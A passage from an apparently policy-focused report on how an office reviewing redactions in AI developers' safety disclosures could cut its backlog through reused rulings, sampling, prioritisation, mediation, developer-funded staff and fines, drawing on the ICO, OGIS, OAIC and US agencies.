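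### Fewer and easier decisions

In the example, the office falls 80 decisions short each year. If developers dropped or readers accepted one disputed redaction in seven because of published rulings, 514 cases would remain and the office could keep up. Texas and Illinois both reuse earlier rulings, though nobody has measured how many disputes this prevents. Reusing rulings should work best for recurring redactions, such as the names of testing firms, and worst for those about unusual incidents.

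Sampling would save more work. If 120 of the 600 redactions concerned test results or safeguards, and the office reviewed all of those but only a quarter of the rest, it would decide 240 cases a year, less than half its capacity. But the other 360 redactions would stand unchecked.

A legislature might prefer to limit review to material redactions. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner to prioritise FOI complaints with "significant public interest"* describes a similar approach at the ICO, which gives priority to complaints of significant public interest, such as those about large amounts of public money or vulnerable people. The ICO gave priority to 250 cases in the first year and closed them in 10 weeks on average. Of the 146 that ended in a formal decision, 58 went at least partly against the public body, which the office said was not very different from its usual rate. Priority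 brought earlier answers in the most important cases, but it didn't increase the number of decisions, and other complainants had to wait behind them.

An AI office would have more trouble than the ICO choosing its priorities. The ICO can usually tell from a request what someone wants to know, but whether a redaction is material depends on the hidden text. Someone would have to skim all 600 passages to pick out the ones worth a full decision. Developers could do a first sort by stating which conclusion in the document depends on each redacted passage, with a penalty for false answers.

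Informal settlement can be fast. The Office of Government Information Services, which mediates federal records disputes, took on 6,061 cases in the year to September 2025 and closed 6,088, 99% of them within 90 days (OGIS, 2026). The office doesn't have to write rulings that would survive in court. An AI developer might well agree to replace an exact figure with a range after one phone call, but getting it to release an embarrassing test result would probably require an order.

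### Paying for reviewers

Hiring more staff is the most direct remedy, since two more decisions a week would end the shortfall in the example. Fees from requesters won't pay for the extra staff, as federal agencies collected $2.5 million in fees in 2025, or 0.38% of what they spent on information requests. AI developers can afford much more than requesters can, and New York already makes them cover the costs of its AI office.

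The cost of reviewing redactions would be small for a large frontier developer. Suppose a specialist costs $300,000 a year and decides two redactions a week. Six specialists would cost $1.8 million a year and could decide up to 624 redactions. If they reviewed 600, each review would cost $3,000. The harder problem would be finding six people with the right expertise who don't work for a developer.

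Charging for each redaction would discourage needless ones, but it would also let a developer pay less by blacking out a whole page as one redaction instead of five separate phrases. A yearly fee that doesn't depend on the number of redactions, like New York's, avoids this.

Companies seem to redact more when redacting is easier, as they did with contracts after the SEC stopped requiring a formal request for each one. A fine for claims with no reasonable basis might therefore reduce the queue. But a fine that was too high, or applied to honest mistakes, would also lead a developer's lawyers to leave the awkward paragraph out of the document. A fine is safest for claims that a company could easily have checked, such as calling something secret when it is already on the company's website.

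### Speed at the expense of quality

An office can also shrink its queue by doing less with each case. In February 2026, the ICO began sorting complaints about personal data by how much harm they alleged. The minister Ian Murray said the office had introduced this framework to address its backlog, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2026). Two campaign groups, the Good Law Project and the Open Rights Group, threatened to sue. They claim the office will file complaints of low or moderate harm "for information purposes only" and never investigate them, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*. The ICO replied that its initial screening legally counts as an investigation.

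If the ICO is right, it can record a case as investigated after a much shorter investigation than a complainant would expect. In the first three months of 2026, it answered 67.6% of these complaints within six months, up from 52.0% in the previous quarter. The framework was new, so it may have had little to do with the improvement, but later figures will be hard to interpret because faster answers could reflect shorter investigations.

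Australia's OAIC reports that it finalized 2,470 reviews in 2024–25, a 41% increase, but issued only 248 decisions. In the first quarter of 2026, applicants withdrew 233 of the 548 cases it closed. Some of these applicants had probably received their documents by then and others may have given up, but the totals don't separate the two groups.

In August 2025, the US Energy Department asked people who had filed requests before October 2024 to confirm that they were still interested, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). Anyone who missed the notice risked losing a request that had already waited at least ten months. The department's backlog still grew that fiscal year, from 1,629 requests to 2,277.

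An AI office under pressure could take an even easier shortcut by approving redactions after reading only the developer's explanation. Few people would find out, because the passage would stay hidden. The office should therefore publish how many decisions it made after reading the full text, how many cases are waiting, and how long the oldest has waited. A second reviewer could also review a few approved redactions each year to see whether they reach the same decision.
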